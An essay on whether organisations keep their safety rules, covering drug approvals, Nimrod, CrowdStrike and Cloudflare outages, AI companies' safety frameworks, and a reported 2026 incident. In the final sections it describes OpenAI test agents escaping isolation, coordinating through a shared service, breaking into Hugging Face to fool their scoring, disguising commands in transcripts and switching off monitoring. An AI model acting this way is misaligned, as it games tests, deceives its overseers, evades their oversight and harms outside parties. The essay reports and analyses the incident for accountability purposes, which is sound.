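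In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed accelerated approvals, which let patients have a drug on early evidence that it may work. Of 278 such approvals, 104 still had unfinished trials. Some of these trials were on schedule, but 35 of the 104 approvals had trials past their original completion date. That is a third of the unfinished group and 13% of all the approvals. A few of the late trials were many years overdue, and doctors continued to prescribe the drugs.

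Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still wants something from the regulator. The law also made it easier to withdraw a drug when the trial fails, which addresses the problem with Makena.

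### What safety engineers report

Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *System Safety Practice*, surveyed engineers about their work. They received 124 replies, 93 of them complete, mainly from people in aerospace, carmaking and industrial plants. When asked how often economic factors strongly influence the handling of hazards, 36% answered "often", 48% said rarely or occasionally, and 9% saw no such influence.

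The respondents came from professional groups and social media, and at most about 5% of members in each channel replied. Engineers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, or those in the worst companies may have been too busy. With about 93 answers, the 36% could also be off by ten percentage points in either direction by chance. The result suggests that such pressure is common but not universal.

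The comments were just as divided. Twenty-four people described employers who misunderstood or undervalued safety, and twenty described supportive ones. One person said that safety at their last two workplaces was "a check box activity at best". Others complained that their work came too late to affect the design.

### Nimrod and documents that changed nobody's mind

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not reach a fire and which had no automatic system to put one out.

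BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. It spent nearly four years on the work and charged more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave's official review found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard was among those nobody had dealt with. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had no part in the work, and few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

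A reviewer could have found the open hazards by counting them. Haddon-Cave thought hardly anyone looked because everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". But the Nimrods were ageing and flying harder than before, and engineers had added hot pipes and refuelling equipment that were not in the original design. The aircraft also had a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to accept.

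Rae and Alexander found similar cases elsewhere. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. The pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero. The crew explained this with a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, tried a different version of the test and declared it a success. The well blew out that day and killed 11 people. In the factory that made the 787's batteries, staff scanned every battery for defects, but at a resolution too low to show them.

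In each case, people carried out a real check and became more confident, though the check had given them little information or, on the rig, a warning. Rae and Alexander think this happens most when people already believe a system is safe, when success means finding no problems, or when it is too late to fix anything. They chose four well-documented failures and had no comparison group, so they cannot say how common this is. To find out, they suggest counting how often safety work significantly changes a design or how people operate a system.

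Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and involve the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. Rae and Alexander thought a new name would cause confusion but agreed with the reason for it. The defence ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his 2009 statement, and set up an independent airworthiness authority, the Military Aviation Authority. Its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on their common pitfalls, with Nimrod as an example. The ministry did change its rules, but it is much harder to establish whether British military aircraft became safer as a result.

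### Where enforcement reduced harm

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the companies it inspects at random. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the agency chose at random, a tendency to inspect more careful companies is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also used random assignment.

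Inspections that prevent falls and cuts may do nothing to prevent explosions. On the day the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out, the rig's managers were celebrating seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day of work.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that when eight hospitals around the world introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed.

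The Canadian province of Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly whether they used a checklist. Almost all reported using one in more than 90% of operations. David Urbach and colleagues compared patients before and after the change at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed. But in two Norwegian hospitals, where researchers trained the staff and randomised the order in which departments adopted the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

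Most likely, many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start. The studies do not prove this, because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they recorded complications, but they show that high reported compliance is poor evidence of a benefit.

In defence, the US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably because a pipe burst. SUBSAFE covers every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine return to the surface. Before a submarine may dive, the shipyard has to produce physical evidence, such as test records for each weld, and an authority separate from the people running the construction schedule checks that evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA learn from SUBSAFE.

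Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Luck cannot explain such a large drop, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Many of the submarines lost early on were primitive, and designs, materials and training would have improved without the programme.

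The evidence for safety cases is thinner. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it began to require them in 1992, compared with one in roughly 20 years of production before that. If the danger had stayed the same, the chance of 34 years without another would be about 18%, so the record is encouraging but could be luck. Britain also changed its regulator and much of its equipment at the same time.

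Gleirscher and Nyokabi searched for published studies of whether the usual methods reduce the dangers from software and control systems, and did not find one. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, say that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and want researchers to study everyday work instead of accidents. Meanwhile, an organisation can test its own reviewers by giving them a safety case with ten planted mistakes, some serious, and counting how many they find.

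## Whether software and AI companies follow their own rules

Most of the evidence on whether software and AI companies follow their own rules comes from the companies' published accounts of their failures and from outsiders who score the companies' public promises. Inquiries with the power to demand documents, like those that investigated the Space Shuttle accidents, have only just begun in software and AI.

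### Changes that skip the stages

The security company CrowdStrike was following its own rule on staged release when it caused one of the largest computer outages in history. The rule covered new versions of Falcon, the program that watches customers' computers for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that each version went to the company's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The outage came from one of the small files that CrowdStrike regularly sent out to tell Falcon what new kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and released them without stages.

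At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

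CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A definition listed 21 pieces of information for Falcon to check, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests, and in the first four sets of instructions of this kind, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing item. One of the two new sets released on 19 July required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

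CrowdStrike had trusted the new file because of a stress test in March, an automatic validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these could have revealed the fault, because the test and the earlier releases had used the wildcard, and the validator had also been written on the assumption that there were 21 items. A first stage would have revealed it almost at once, because the file crashed practically every machine that used it. Teams need thousands of sessions to find a rare fault, but a dozen of CrowdStrike's own computers would have been enough to find this one.

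The exemption existed because customers who receive a file describing a new attack a day late are exposed for that day. But the file of 19 July was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it by an hour would probably have done little harm. Staying a version or two behind did not protect customers, because the file went to every Windows machine running any version of the software released since February.

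CrowdStrike then began releasing new files in stages, first to a canary group and then to progressively larger groups, with time to collect data between steps. Customers can now choose when and where to install the files. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

In June 2024, CrowdStrike could truthfully have told an auditor that it released Falcon in stages, even though some changes reached customers' machines without staging. The auditor would have learned more by asking for a list of every route by which a change could reach a customer's machine, and which of those routes had no stages.

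Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had the same gap more than a year later. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise bots. Cloudflare's systems made a new copy of this file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles web traffic. Engineers took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again.

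The second outage, on 5 December, is more instructive because the engineers used staged release for only one of their two changes. They gradually rolled out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web framework. An internal testing tool did not work with this change, so they switched the tool off through a separate configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes.

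Cloudflare had started work on safer configuration changes after the November outage but had not finished it. Later in December it announced a plan to release configuration changes in stages, with the same checks and automatic rollback it already used for software.

Nobody appears to have measured how often software companies bypass their own release stages. Outage reports, like accident inquiries, cover only failures, so they leave out every company that skipped a stage without causing an outage. A company could easily measure its own record by working out what share of the changes that reached all its users in a month had gone through the stages.

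### What AI companies promise

Outsiders can read an AI developer's frontier safety framework even if they cannot see how the company applies it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

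The low scores partly reflect a deliberately high standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth explains only part of the shortfall.

The frameworks were weakest on looking for new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% for committing to do this, and most wrote only about familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven had nothing on internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. They did better on setting out how they would decide whether to go ahead with a release, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

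Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third in their scoring. They disclose SaferAI's involvement and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check them. They scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with good unwritten practices would score too low and one that ignored its own document would score too high.

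The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, tries to grade conduct as well. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The worst results were for plans to keep control of extremely capable AI, where no company scored above a D+.

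Some of the indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute had organised. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. The difference between a C and an F is probably meaningful, but one as small as that between a C+ and a C may not be.

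### Whether they keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on these indicators, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

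Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, met only four. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the eleven companies mostly don't develop their own models. But at least one company had met each of the security indicators without revealing anything important, so the others could probably have said more.

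High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies scored 100% for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them had no product that made either. Other promises, such as "advancing privacy", were too vague to test. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them.

Whether a company has published a document is much easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies began signing a promise to publish safety frameworks, and twenty eventually signed. Eight had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These included all three Chinese signatories, as well as Western companies such as IBM and Mistral. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, to publish a full framework.

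Companies with safety frameworks sometimes publish their safety reports late. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing its first safety report on the model, and explained that the release was experimental. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised in its draft framework to share test results. It published a report the following month. Researchers can still learn from a late report, but nobody outside the company can use it to object before the release.

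Testing periods have also become shorter. In July 2026 Axios reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they had been given before. Testers often have to share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot finish large tests in that time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* had reported a similar change at OpenAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster.

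Neither report shows that a company broke a promise, because the companies promised to test models before release but not for any set length of time. The testers are also in a weak position to complain. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

### Whether the promises last

Anthropic's original 2023 policy made the industry's best-known promise, that the company would not train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that commitment, but promised to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors did. It turned stronger protections, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

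Besides the fear of falling behind less careful developers, Anthropic cited unclear test results, a problem that any builder who relies on thresholds should take seriously. It had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly, which would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A company that paused on this evidence would have had trouble convincing others to do the same.

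Anthropic also thought it might be impossible to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic said that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have defeated their purpose.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that Anthropic's promise had always been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct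 them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it will not honour. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. They value the new Risk Reports, which explain why the company went ahead and cover some models it uses only internally.

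They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest some promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

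The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. They complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the levels at which it expected to have to pause, so it did not break its promise in the ordinary sense, but this makes little difference to anyone who was relying on the promise. The policy worked while it was not too burdensome to follow. For example, Anthropic credits it with speeding up its filters against biological weapons. But the company withdrew the part that could have stopped it from building new models. Williams and Freund are probably right that the new version is more honest, but that is also a reason to give less weight to any promise that a company can withdraw by itself.

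According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

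In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option of a pause, provided that the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, but no company offered to pause before the others did.

Companies sometimes keep their voluntary limits even when doing so costs them money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost the contract.

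Companies have to revise their frameworks as they learn, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a revision improves a framework or weakens it. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. A company could largely solve this problem by publishing a list of changes with each new version and explaining why it removed any commitment.

### The break-in of July 2026

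In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its own models could exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. The tests depended on each copy of a model, or agent, working alone in a closed environment. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another. Agents also reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and gained access to accounts at other companies.

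METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

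Some agents also learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found small disguises of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This makes monitoring in general less reliable, because both automatic monitors and human investigators depend on such records.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring then missed the attack. The table combines that account with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

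| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using an improvised message board. Testing continues. |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up the message board they later use for the attack |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
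| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

If OpenAI had kept an assumption register, "agents under test cannot reach the internet or one another" would have been among its most important entries. The discovery in May disproved half of this assumption, and the June alert disproved the other half. Either could have triggered a stop to all such tests until engineers had restored and checked the isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

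OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight does make the signals look clearer, especially if staff were dealing with many other alerts at the time. But the May and June warnings were more than vague statistical signs, because in both cases people at OpenAI found out what the agents were doing.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own test environment. Stronger containment alone would therefore leave part of the cause in place. OpenAI's technical report sets out changes to containment, monitoring, model training and incident response. Forlini adds that OpenAI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely.

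Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a model can do harm earlier, during training or internal tests.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI invited METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It praised OpenAI's openness and said the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

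OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the escape in May. It also excluded the company's own response and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it points out. METR also admits that it considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

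One commenter under the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for these terms. The commenter thought the law should require an investigation after a serious incident, run by a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, which investigates air crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would need investigators who can run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

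The commenter's proposal seems right for serious cases. Air-crash investigators do not need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage or criticise the airline. An invited investigator can still learn a lot, as METR did, but the company decides which questions the investigator may ask.

### California's lawsuit and the European inquiries

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

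According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. If these figures are right, outsiders knew of about a third. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders could not judge that without seeing them.

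California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for a company of this size. The court might count violations differently, but the orders are likely to matter more than the fines.

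OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also claimed to have made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar trouble, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings.

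*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies by 6 December. Besides the disputed research exemption, The Next Web noted another possible gap in the law. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because it was an unreleased prototype.

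The companies have also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) named itself one day after finding the evidence. OpenAI later presented its findings at a security conference and published a 37-page report. Anthropic disclosed unintended actions on other people's websites that it had found by searching its own records. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare explained their mistakes in enough detail for competitors to learn from them.

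What a company discloses can be used against it in court. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer that never looked for such behaviour, or never published it, would have given him less evidence. If every developer had to report serious incidents under the same rules, including incidents during internal tests, the most candid developer would be at much less of a disadvantage.

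### How far scores measure conduct

The three sets of scores put the companies in roughly similar order:

| Company | Text of its framework | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |

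Much of this agreement may exist because all three reward companies for publishing material. Microsoft did well on the White House commitments but poorly on its framework, which suggests that results also depend heavily on which questions are asked.

OpenAI came first or second in every column and then had the most serious publicly known incident of the year. The Future of Life Institute had ranked it first for assessing risks, partly because of its work with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, only days after an OpenAI team had noticed models under test reaching the internet. The reviewers needed this kind of information, but OpenAI did not publish it until August. Without knowing about the escape, the reviewers still identified the right area of risk when they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely.

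OpenAI's known incidents do not show that it is less safe than companies with lower scores. A developer with poor monitoring may have had worse incidents without noticing them, and one that publishes little may have noticed them and not disclosed them. A count of known incidents ranks companies no better than a score does, because it partly measures how hard each company looked for incidents.

An incident count is more useful if the company also publishes the share of planted test cases its monitors caught and how long the company took to act on the first warning. OpenAI's timeline shows about seven weeks between the first sign that isolation had failed and the day the company learned what its agents had done.
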